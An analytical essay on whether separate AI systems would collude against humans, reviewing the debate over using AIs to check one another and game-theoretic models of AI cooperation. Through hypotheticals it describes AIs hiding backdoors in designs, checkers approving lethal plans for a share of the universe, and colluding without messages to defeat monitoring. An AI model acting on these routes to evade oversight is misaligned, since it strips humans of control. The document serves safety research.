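# How AI risk writers have argued that separate AI systems would act together against humans

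## What the claim says and what it has to show

In many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, several AI systems act together to take control from humans, even though different companies built them or they have different goals. Writers often make this prediction in response to a particular safety proposal.

Developers train AI systems on examples and rewards instead of writing down what a system should want, and they cannot reliably tell what goals the finished system has. A system may therefore be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Even if nobody learns to rule this out, developers could still build several AIs, have them check one another's work, and reward any AI that exposes a deception. Humans would then stay safe even though they could not fully trust any of the machines. Boston College's *Using Game Theory to Make AI Safe*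 compares this to getting a second opinion, since someone who lacks her advisers' expertise may still recognise which of them is right by hearing them debate.

The engineer Eric Drexler develops the proposal in more detail in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). In his design, some AI systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. Humans choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and other systems monitor the work and report back. Thane Ruthenis describes and rejects a blunter version in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023). In that version, AIs whose goals conflict with ours probably conflict with each other too, so they have no reason to be loyal to each other. Since humans decide where and how each AI runs, they can set conditions that favour the AIs betraying one another.

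Using AIs to check one another depends on them not colluding, that is, not cooperating in secret. In *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), Peter McCluskey compares this to the US constitution, which he says is effective only because politicians have a limited ability to collude.

### Five premises

The prediction that the AIs would collude is part of a broader claim that distinct AIs, meaning AIs that differ in developer, training or goals, would act together against humans. The broader claim has no settled name and is called the solidarity claim here. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gives probably its best-known statement in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where twenty superintelligences (AIs far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) cooperate and leave humanity out. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,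 he and Nate Soares discuss the checking proposal under the heading *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* They answer that AIs smart enough to matter would "likely collude".

For the claim to hold, five things have to be true together:

1. Several capable, distinct AIs exist at the same time.
2. Each of them would gain if humans lost control.
3. They can reach a deal, or can act in step without one.
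4. They can rely on each other to keep to it.
5. Humans can neither join the AIs' arrangement nor outbid it with an offer that the AIs would believe. This is the exclusion premise.

Not everyone who accepts the conclusion accepts that several AIs will exist. In another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether the future will be multipolar, with several AIs of comparable power and no dominant one, or whether one AI with a head start will control everything. If one AI controls everything, the solidarity claim does not apply. Humans may be in just as much trouble, but for a different reason that needs its own argument.

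Misalignment alone does not imply that each AI would gain from a revolt. An AI with modest wants might easily get what it wants from humans, without the risk of failing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the stakes are usually higher, at least where humans use AIs to help build an aligned superintelligence, one that wants what humans want. If the project succeeds, the misaligned AIs that did the work never get another chance at the universe's resources. So an AI that would otherwise be willing to wait may have a strong motive to act just before the project is complete. The argument assumes that training produces AIs with large, long-range ambitions.

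Two AIs might both want a pact and find a way to divide the gains that suits them, but each might still expect the other to cheat as soon as the humans were gone. An argument that a pact would benefit both therefore doesn't show that they would keep to it.

The solidarity claim depends heavily on the exclusion premise, which gets less attention than it deserves. Taken alone, proof that very intelligent agents are good at finding and keeping bargains would be reassuring, because humans also have something to offer and the AIs could bargain with them. The solidarity claim also has to show that whatever lets the AIs trust each other fails between AIs and humans. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this directly. They say AIs might inspect each other's minds or jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both trust, while humans could not tell an honest design for such an AI from one that would cheat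 them. That is a reason humans could not join this kind of arrangement, but it leaves open whether they could outbid it by some simpler means, such as paying in advance.

Whether the AIs would act together is also a separate question from whether they would win. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) assumes that a huge population of AIs coordinates against humanity and argues only that it could then succeed. A reader can accept that argument and still doubt that the AIs would coordinate, or expect them to coordinate and lose. The two questions are related, though, because an AI that expects the revolt to fail has less to gain from joining it.

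The claim has to cover only as many AIs as a takeover would need. If three systems out of ten could take control, it makes no difference whether the other seven stay loyal to humans. If a single informer could stop the plan, all ten have to join. Drexler lists both cases among the conditions that affect collusion, which is easier when only some of the systems need to take part and fragile when all of them must. People who talk about what "the AIs" would do often leave unclear which case they have in mind.

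### Four forms of acting together

The texts describe at least four ways in which AIs might end up on the same side.

- In a deal, AIs agree on terms that each expects the other to keep. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues put one into their scenario AI 2027 (2025), between an American and a Chinese AI.
- In correlated action, AIs do the same thing at the same time for similar reasons, without an agreement, much as depositors empty a bank when they all hear the same news.
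- With shared goals, AIs that came out of similar training want the same outcome, so each helps the others and asks for nothing back.
- In a merger, AIs hand their resources to a single agent or joint body that serves the goals of all of them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, distinguished deals from mergers in a 2008 mailing-list message, *trade or merge?* If two companies trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more difficulty getting managers and staff to serve the owners' interests. Dai suggested that two AIs face the same choice and that merging, by creating a third AI, might suit them much better than it suits companies. His later post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) describes the merged agent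 as a combination of the AIs' utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that they try to maximise. A merger removes the temptation to cheat later, because no separate parties remain. Its success depends instead on the moment when the AIs hand over their resources, and on each AI's ability to check that the new agent will serve it.

An example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) shows why it matters which form an author means. A future model, GPT-6, has the chance to hide a backdoor in some code, which a later model, GPT-8, could use to escape. If the two have different goals, GPT-6 has to expect something in return from a model that may not exist yet and that could take the benefit without returning the favor. If they have the same goals, GPT-6 needs nothing in return, because GPT-8's success is also its own. The backdoor would look the same in both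 cases, but the remedies differ. Giving AIs reasons to distrust each other could wreck a deal but would do nothing about shared goals. Training AIs in different ways might prevent shared goals but leave deals possible.

### Copies and distinct AIs

Developers run thousands or millions of copies of a model, all with the same trained parameters. The claim that these copies would cooperate assumes less than the claim that distinct AIs would, and it also proves less. Copies have the same dispositions because they come from the same training, so if one wants a certain future for the world, the others want it too. Each can also predict the others fairly well by considering what it would do itself. For practical purposes, Yudkowsky and Soares count instances that all work toward the same end as pieces of one AI.

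On that way of counting, a model that checks the output of its own copy is checking its own work, so it would be unsurprising if it missed or ignored problems. Defenders of the checking proposal know this. Drexler lists similarity between the actors, such as shared histories and objectives, among the conditions that help collusion, and he recommends systems with different histories and opposed objectives. Evidence that copies collude therefore supports his design as much as it raises doubts about it. AI 2027 describes both kinds of cooperation. In its scenario, 400,000 copies of one American AI work almost as a single mind, and that AI then reaches an agreement with a Chinese rival whose goals differ. Only the agreement with the rival is an instance of the solidarity claim.

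The distinction between copies of one model and different models is not perfectly sharp. Even copies can be rivals if their goal refers to themselves, since two instances that each want a reward for themselves want different things. Models from different companies may also have similar values. Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be much closer by default to those of GPT-8, or of another company's model trained in a similar way, than to those of a given human. He adds that different training might also make AI motivations differ more than human values usually do. How similar real systems are is an empirical question, and the answer determines how much of the case for cooperation among copies also applies to different models.

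### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of two parties who would do well to cooperate but each have a reason not to. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two bank robbers are held separately, and a prosecutor offers each of them freedom for testifying against a silent partner. If both confess, they serve time with early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating, and confessing counts as defecting. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) gives the conventional payoffs, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in a well-known computer tournament. The first number in each cell is your payoff, and higher is better.

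| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason like this end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This holds however likely the other is to cooperate. If the other cooperates with probability q, you get 3q on average by cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, by defecting, which is larger for every value of q.

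The result changes when the two choices depend on each other. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability r. Cooperating is then worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better when r exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent. Much of the debate over AI cooperation is about what could link the two choices.

The checking proposal tries to put AIs in the position of the robbers, with humans as the prosecutor. But the story assumes that the prosecutor will honor the offer to free the one who talks, and that both robbers believe this. An AI that considers informing on another AI has to ask whether the humans will honor their offer.

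### Whose promise is worth more

In an example with invented numbers, two AIs can take 100 units of resources without humans and split them, 50 each, or one of them can side with the humans, who promise it 60. Whichever side it joins will win, but it gets nothing if that side breaks its promise. If the other AI keeps its word with probability q and the humans keep theirs with probability p, siding with the other AI is worth 50q and siding with the humans is worth 60p. The first AI therefore joins the other AI when 50q is greater than 60p.

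| Other AI keeps its word (q) | Humans keep theirs (p) | Human offer | Value of siding with the AI | Value of siding with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 60 | 45 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 80 | 45 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 100 | 45 | 40 |

When both promises are equally credible, the larger offer wins and the humans keep their informer. When human credibility (p) falls to 0.7, the AI switches to the other side, and a larger human offer wins it back. In the last row, the humans promise all 100 units and still lose, as they must whenever p is less than half of q, the credibility of the AIs' promise. This is the outbidding form of the exclusion premise. Those who expect AIs to unite are in effect arguing that q will be high and p low. Drexler's recommendations, such as diverse systems and narrow channels of communication, are meant to lower q.

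The result also depends on the assumption that either side would win. If the AIs' joint attempt worked only half the time and failure was worth nothing, siding with the other AI at q = 0.9 would be worth 22.5, and the original offer of 60 would be worth more whenever p was above 0.375.

One more change shows why copies are a special case. Suppose the AI values each unit the other AI gets half as much as a unit of its own, and an AI that breaks its promise keeps all 100 units. Siding with the other AI is then worth the equivalent of 75 units if that AI keeps its promise and 50 if it cheats. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is 62.5, which is more than the 60 the AI is certain to get from humans. If the two AIs have identical goals, as copies may, siding with the other AI is worth 100 whether or not it cheats, so the AI doesn't need to trust it.

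AIs can have overlapping goals of that kind without feeling sympathy for each other, and the original comparison of 50q with 60p doesn't require them to care about each other at all. Carlsmith also considers AIs with an intrinsic loyalty to AIs as a group, which is closer to what "solidarity" means among people. He sees little reason to favour that hypothesis, because training would have to produce one quite specific goal, whereas an AI with almost any ambitious goal has a reason to compare the two offers and take the better one.

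## Superintelligences that make deals humans cannot join

Yudkowsky first argued at length about AI with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, more than thirteen years before he published the sentence about twenty superintelligences. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from that exchange and the transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. Both debates were mainly about "foom", the idea that an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. An AI that did so might soon be stronger than all its competitors together, and would then have little reason to bargain with any of them.

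Early in the exchange, on 16 November 2008, Hanson posted a list of factors that affect how far the best of several competitors will pull ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky suggested additions in the comments, including "compacts". He wrote that competitors that can make and keep binding agreements to share the proceeds of risky ventures will be less unequal afterward. He listed this among the factors that other people often focus on, and he didn't connect it with leaving humans out. In another addition, he wrote that competitors who share values are more likely to share information, and he gave AI projects with different values as a case where cooperation is less likely. In 2022, however, he expected AIs with different goals to cooperate.

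### Points 34 and 35

*AGI Ruin*, published on 5 June 2022, is Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 34, he argues that humans cannot take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences, for example because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He says that a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences with different goals has "a natural and obvious equilibrium" in which the 20 cooperate with each other but not with humanity. An equilibrium is a situation in which no party could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

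In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. To cooperate, the 20 superintelligences therefore need something that links their choices or penalizes defection. In point 35, Yudkowsky suggests that if AIs can reason about each other's code, or about the range of code another AI might be running, each can make its own choice depend on what the other will do. He concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent", even if humans believe they are playing the agents off against each other.

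In his example of the checking proposal, humans ask one AI to design nanosystems, machines built at the scale of molecules, and ask a second AI to check the designs. The designer secretly wants the universe to contain as many staples as possible, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any agent that checks and approves its designs, so it doesn't have to work out what the checker wants. If the checker can confirm that the commitment is real, it stands to gain half the universe by approving a design that will kill the humans.

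Yudkowsky adds a second version for readers who doubt that AIs could bind themselves in this way. In this version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design. A checker with superhuman abilities can see that the new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker, but the humans can't see the hidden code.

The two points do different amounts of work for the five premises of the solidarity claim.

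| Premise | Point 34 | Point 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Several capable, distinct AIs exist | Assumption: there are 20 | Assumption: there is a designer and a checker |
| Each would gain if humans lost control | Assumption | Assumption: one wants staples, the other paperclips |
| They can reach a deal | Assertion: the outcome is "natural and obvious" | Argument, by way of the example |
| They can rely on each other | No argument | Argument, on condition that they can verify commitments |
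| Humans can neither join nor outbid | One reason why they cannot join, none why they cannot outbid | The same reason, applied to the designer's commitment |

Yudkowsky argues for the second premise elsewhere in the list, where he says nobody knows how to train an AI to have a particular goal. The fourth premise depends on whether AIs could verify each other's commitments, a technical question that has its own literature. Some specialists who accept much of the list have doubts about point 35. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports the views of eight researchers, and point 35 was among the points they disagreed on most.

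### Who has to verify whom

In the example, only one of the two AIs has to verify a promise. The checker approves the design first, so it needs to know that the designer will later do what it promised. The designer only has to see whether its design was approved. Both sides need to verify promises only when each has to act before it can see what the other has done.

The example also shows why a human couldn't take the checker's place. Suppose the designer makes the same offer to a human, who can't tell a real commitment from a fake one and so responds to both in the same way. Only a real commitment would require the designer to give up half the universe, so it has no reason to make one, even if it has nothing against including humans.

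This is a good reason to think that an AI's promises to humans would be worthless. The checking proposal, however, relies on humans' promises to an AI. The checker exposes a dangerous design first and humans reward it later, so the checker has to judge whether they will keep their promise. A superintelligence could be very good at that. It could study the contract, the people who signed it and how they treated earlier AIs that informed. Point 34 does not imply that humans can't make a promise an AI would believe, although the AI might correctly expect them to break the one they actually make.

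The humans would also need to know that a report was true before rewarding it, since a checker might accuse a rival falsely. Whether they could know this depends largely on whether a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. Yudkowsky says in point 30 that no AI output can be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for humans to check. One member of the DeepMind alignment team disagreed, arguing that verifying is easier than generating. Hidden code is a fairly favourable case for the humans, because an informer can point to the exact code and explain what it does. Confirming that a design has no flaws would be much harder. The humans could also throw away any design that a checker objects to and reward only the objections they can confirm. They would lose some good designs this way, but a false accusation would not get a dangerous one built.

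It's less clear that humans could offer enough. Suppose a billion galaxies are within reach, the designer promises the checker half of them, and the checker values each additional galaxy as much as the last. Even if the checker sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the designer's plan will work and the designer will then keep its promise, approving the design is worth an expected 500,000 galaxies. The checker would therefore turn down a promise of one galaxy from the humans even if it trusted them completely. The humans would have to make an offer comparable to the designer's and later control enough of the universe to deliver it. But if the checker has little use for more than one galaxy, it would prefer a certain galaxy from the humans to a tiny chance of many. Whether humans can offer enough to win over the checker therefore depends heavily on what AIs want, and has little to do with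 reading code.

### Asking another AI for help

Humans who can't read a superintelligence's code could ask another AI to read it for them, but they would then have to trust that AI. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether AIs that monitor other AIs' thoughts would be smart enough to understand every trick the monitored AIs might use, yet dumb enough that humans needn't worry about the monitors betraying them. A monitor has to meet both conditions, and finding one that does gets harder as the monitored AIs become more capable.

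Yudkowsky has also argued that people who understood AIs well enough to join such a coalition wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of several AIs, because they could negotiate with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate.

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, one researcher marked point 34 "unclear" and was not convinced that it describes an unusually hard case of corrigibility for the AI that humans would use to help them. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Anyone who had such an AI could send it to deal with the other superintelligences on their behalf, much as people who can't follow a contract hire a lawyer. If so, humans are shut out of the deals only if they have already failed to build a corrigible AI. This makes point 34 weaker as an independent reason for pessimism, but it doesn't rescue the checking proposal, which is attractive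 mainly because it's supposed to work without any AI that humans can fully trust.

Humans could take a middle course by using several helpers and trusting each of them only partly. If three helpers each miss a fraudulent promise one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they all make the same errors, the figure stays at one in ten no matter how many helpers are added. If they are all taking part in the fraud, none of them will report it.

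McCluskey considers a larger version of this idea in *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, which is partly a reply to points 34 and 35. Humans would build many AIs whose goals approximate human values, each with its own random mistakes. If the mistakes were uncorrelated and the AIs had equal bargaining power, the mistakes would tend to cancel, and the deal the AIs reached would be close to what humans want. Humans would be represented in the deal without having to read the AIs' code. McCluskey thinks it "wildly optimistic" to expect mostly uncorrelated mistakes, and that seems right for AIs trained in similar ways.

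### Laws that AIs need for themselves

Hanson expects agreements among AIs to protect humans. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for a place where people valued their skills, goods were cheap and they didn't have to fear theft or violence, rather than look up how the inhabitants had answered a survey about values. Hanson says that until robots are vastly more capable than people, humans should think of them as immigrants and want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once they are, humans will be more like retirees in a foreign country, who have few skills to sell and mainly need the locals to respect their property.

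Hanson argues that the robots will also need a way to keep the peace among themselves. If they use the same law with humans, he expects humanity's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in a very rich world. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he points out that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to live in peace with others who look, talk and act differently. He argues that both sides need to be similar enough to use those methods, but don't need to share values.

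*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, whose author at first doubted Hanson and then partly changed her mind, considers why AIs would extend the law to people who can't defend themselves. At first glance, AIs would rob a human whenever the property, minus the cost of seizing it, was worth more to them than what the human could produce by keeping it. Suppose the property is worth 100, the human would produce 10 with it, and seizing it costs 5. The AIs gain 95 by stealing and 10 by not stealing, so they steal. But if the theft also makes every AI worry about its own property, and the extra guards and lost trade cost the AIs 200, stealing leaves them 105 worse off. Hanson's argument requires theft from humans to impose a large cost of this kind on the AIs.

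Yudkowsky and Soares say in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI would lose almost no trust among other AIs by breaking the rules with humans. Nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn decides he is a thief and refuses to do business with him. In the same way, two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. It would not be inconsistent for an AI to break the rules with humans and keep them with other AIs. And if other AIs could inspect its mind directly, it wouldn't have to treat humans well to show that it was trustworthy.

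The hen comparison works best if the gap in ability between humans and AIs is much wider than any gap among the AIs. If AIs vary greatly in ability, a rule that only agents above a certain level can own property should worry the weaker ones, because stronger AIs might raise the level later. The AIs could instead protect every agent that can make binding commitments and verify those of others. Each AI would then know whether it qualified, and humans would still be excluded. But an AI that expects much more capable successors can't be sure that the test will stay the same. Hanson's argument therefore has some force for AIs that expect to be overtaken, but little for those that expect to remain the most capable.

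The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sided with Yudkowsky on point 34 when he went through *AGI Ruin* point by point. He called it nonsense to hope that AIs would keep humans safe because they wanted a proper rule of law. But he thought the point should have been longer and, as written, wouldn't convince anyone who wasn't already convinced.

One reader suggested that whether humans are left out of such deals might depend on how quickly AIs improve. If they improved slowly, they would live under human laws and norms at every stage. By the time many of them were superintelligent, everyone might expect everyone else to follow those norms, and humans could still take part. Another commenter replied that this history would make no difference. The AIs could spend eight years in a human economy under human law, and once their combined power exceeded humanity's, they could negotiate a new legal system that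 would take effect when the humans were dead. The reader answered that laws are hard to change even when individuals would prefer different ones.

The commenter is right that an old law doesn't bind agents who can all agree to replace it. But they must first reach that agreement, and proposing it is risky for an AI while humans still have power. The plan may fail if the AI approaches another that is loyal to humans or would rather collect a reward. Point 34 doesn't explain how the AIs would find each other and agree in secret, which it needs to do if the transition is slow.

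### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky and Soares still use the argument about verification in the supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*, and have added evidence from existing systems, including a claim that AIs can already send each other secret messages even when developers trained them separately. The larger change is a second reason for excluding humans. They write in the book that humans won't have abilities that make them worth including in trade or treaties with minds that think so much faster. This reason would apply even if humans could read an AI's code perfectly.

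Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a city where the law gives mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running over a board with options written on it. The human residents are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the mice will end up with little or no real power, though nobody can say exactly when the arrangement will break down or what will replace it. In their answer to the checking proposal in *If Anyone Builds It*, they also describe a city of sociopaths that a few children nominally govern. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children have a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. The rewards may work for a while, but probably not once the sociopaths can take the chest.

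In both examples, the weaker side starts with legal power that it can't defend for long. Humans are in a stronger position as long as they control the chips and electricity that AIs run on. Suppose a joint revolt would win the AIs 100 units with probability P and nothing otherwise. The AIs would do better on average under a reliable peaceful settlement if it gave humans less than 100(1 − P) of the 100 units. Humans could therefore ask for almost 40 units if P were 0.6, and almost 5 if it were 0.95.

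McCluskey thinks that humans may have this kind of bargaining power for a while. He doubts that AIs at roughly human level will cooperate well enough to act as one agent, because developers probably won't select them for skill at modelling other minds, which evolution did select for in people. Humans might therefore get some of their own values into whatever shared goal the AIs eventually adopt. He thinks this is very much possible, but he is "quite nervous" because it is hard to analyse.

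McCluskey's examples of weaker groups in *Cooperation with and between AGIs* are less bleak than the mice. Cats get food and medical care from humans, although humans also cooperate to have them spayed and the cats have no say in it. The Amish can negotiate lower medical fees because they expel members who start lawsuits, so doctors can believe their promise not to sue without reading anyone's mind. But McCluskey considers the Amish position fairly tenuous, noting that they are thriving in North America but failed to keep their culture going in Europe.

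A settlement also has to hold after the balance of power changes. Suppose humans settle for 30 units while a revolt has a 60 percent chance of success. The AIs keep 70, more than the 60 they could expect from fighting. If their chance of success later rises to 95 percent and they would lose nothing else by revolting, they can expect 95 from a revolt and have a reason to break the agreement. The humans would have needed to know in advance that the AIs would keep their word even then, and according to point 34, humans can't check this. Without that knowledge, they would have to take their share early and in a form the AIs couldn't take back, or keep enough control over the hardware that revolting never became the AIs' better option.

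## How AIs might come to trust one another

Two AIs that plan to take control from humans and divide the gains each need a reason to believe the other will keep its side of the deal. In point 35 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky suggests that they could get one by examining each other's code. Other writers expect AIs to infer each other's choices from their own, or to merge, which would leave no separate party to cheat. Reading code has the most mathematics behind it, but nearly all of it concerns short programs that look nothing like a modern AI.

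### Programs that recognise their copies

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has the players of a prisoner's dilemma submit computer programs that choose for them. Each program can read the other's text before it cooperates or defects. The mathematician John von Neumann pointed out in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, and Tennenholtz uses both roles. His program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

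If you and the other player both submit this program, you each get 3 under the payoffs in the earlier table. If you switch to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and you get at most 1. Because neither of you can gain by switching, Tennenholtz calls this pair of programs a program equilibrium. The payoffs are the same as in the ordinary dilemma, but changing your program now also changes what the other program does.

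This makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if the other player submits a program that always defects, nothing you submit will earn you more than 1. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can also sustain, as an equilibrium, any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it, which here is 1. Suppose your program always cooperates, mine defects 60 percent of the time, and each punishes any change in the other. You average 1.2 and I average 4.2, yet you can't do better by switching. AIs that read each other's code can therefore enforce a deal, but they have to settle its terms some other way.

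The equilibrium is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program, which doesn't change what the program does, is enough to make the other defect. An American AI and a Chinese AI would fail the comparison. Tennenholtz's program shows how copies could trust each other, but the solidarity claim is already easiest to defend for copies.

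### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it can't. It looks for the proof in a standard formal system for arithmetic, which can describe programs because every program can be written as a number. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

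When FairBot A meets FairBot B, both cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This outcome is not obvious. A cooperates only if it can prove that B will, and B only if it can prove that A will, so both cooperating and both defecting look consistent. They couldn't find out by running each other, because A would have to run B running A, and so on without end.

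Under Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because the statement seems to mean only that proofs are reliable. It follows that proving the statement is enough to show that a proof of P exists. The argument for the two FairBots runs as follows.

1. Let P be the statement that A and B both cooperate.
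2. Suppose there is a proof of P. Then there is a proof that B cooperates, so A finds it and cooperates. There is also a proof that A cooperates, so B finds it and cooperates.
3. So if there is a proof of P, P is true. This follows from the way the two programs work, and the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove P.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, cooperates and gets 3.

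The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be a sentence that means "if there is a proof of L, then P is true". Suppose there is a proof of L. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. L and the statement that L has a proof together imply P, so the system can prove P. By assumption, if there is a proof of P, then P is true. So if there is a proof of L, P is true, which is what L says. This argument is a proof of L, and since L has a proof, P follows.

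The argument does not require A and B to have the same source code. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, use different formal systems. Distinct AIs could therefore, in principle, use proof-based cooperation.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could get 5 by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The table gives your payoff for each pairing.

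| Your program | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate only with exact copies | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot is a simple model of the exclusion premise. It exploits a program that always cooperates, only because that program would cooperate whatever PrudentBot did. Humans who couldn't tell whether an AI was about to betray them would be in much the same position, since they couldn't make their own cooperation depend on what the AI was going to do.

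Small changes in design can reverse these results. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect sounds friendlier than FairBot, but two such programs defect against each other, because by Löb's theorem each can prove that the other will defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes similar surprises and lists ten open problems. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since solved one of them in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). When the friendlier-sounding program meets a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a given length, the friendlier-sounding program cooperates and gets 0, while FairBot defects and gets 5. They also refuted one of the 2022 paper's examples and traced the outcomes of some other pairings to an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be.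 If specialists can't always tell how two programs of a few lines will interact, it is a large step to assume that AIs could do so for systems of their own size. The proof searches are also far too slow to run in practice, and Duclaux and colleagues worked out their results by reasoning about the programs instead of running them.

### How much each has to see

Real AIs would probably see only part of each other, and Duclaux and colleagues have modelled this case too. They gave each of eight simple programs a set of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. A program cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it was willing to cooperate with reached a threshold, which they called the program's caution. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the program's information removed.

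Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47 percent transparency. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population in which the more successful programs spread reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was only 14 percent for information about behaviour and 7 percent for information about the text of the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

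The exact figures depend on the eight programs and on the answers to the unsolved proof questions. With the opposite answers, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The link with caution probably holds more generally. An AI should be more cautious when it would lose more if betrayed, and two AIs considering a revolt would risk nearly everything. They would need to know much more about each other than two AIs tempted to approve each other's sloppy work. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that developers who use AIs to check one another should control what the AIs can learn about each other, which fits Drexler's advice to keep their channels of communication narrow.

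### Reasoning alike

Barasz and colleagues trace an older argument for cooperation, which requires no code, to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. He argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate even if they play only once. In the version Barasz and colleagues quote, each player reasons that the other is very similar and in the same situation, so both will make the same choice, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. They will therefore get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". He thought the players only needed to know that they had similar abilities, a claim that Barasz and colleagues call controversial.

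If the argument works for AIs, they could collude without exchanging any messages, so anyone trying to prevent collusion by monitoring their communication would find nothing.

The argument requires more than similar behaviour, though, because each AI also has to believe that if it cooperates, the other is more likely to cooperate too. Suppose you think the other AI will cooperate with probability 0.9 if you cooperate and 0.3 if you defect. Cooperating is worth 2.7 on average and defecting is worth 2.2, so you should cooperate. Now suppose the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.9, because the other AI cooperates with almost everyone. Cooperating is then worth 2.85 and defecting 4.6. You now do better by defecting, even though the other AI is more cooperative, because your choice is much weaker evidence of what it will do.

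The AIs must also be willing to treat their own choices as evidence in this way. Many decision theorists say they shouldn't, because a player's choice has no effect on what the other player does, and defecting is better whatever the other does. Two AIs that both reasoned like this would both defect, even though they would be just as similar as two that cooperated. The comparison with the students explains why good reasoners might agree on an answer, but not which one. Ken Binmore, a game theorist, objected on different grounds. He held that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently, and to exploit them when they play badly.

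Different bargaining positions can also keep two AIs from cooperating. Suppose each believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability 0.8. With the usual payoffs, each should cooperate, since 0.8 is above the threshold of 5/7. But suppose humans reward one AI well for its loyalty, so that mutual defection is worth 2.5 to it instead of 1. Its threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91 percent, so it should defect. If the other AI knows this, it can no longer expect them to choose alike, and it has no reason to cooperate either. Humans might therefore be able to disrupt such cooperation by treating the AIs differently.

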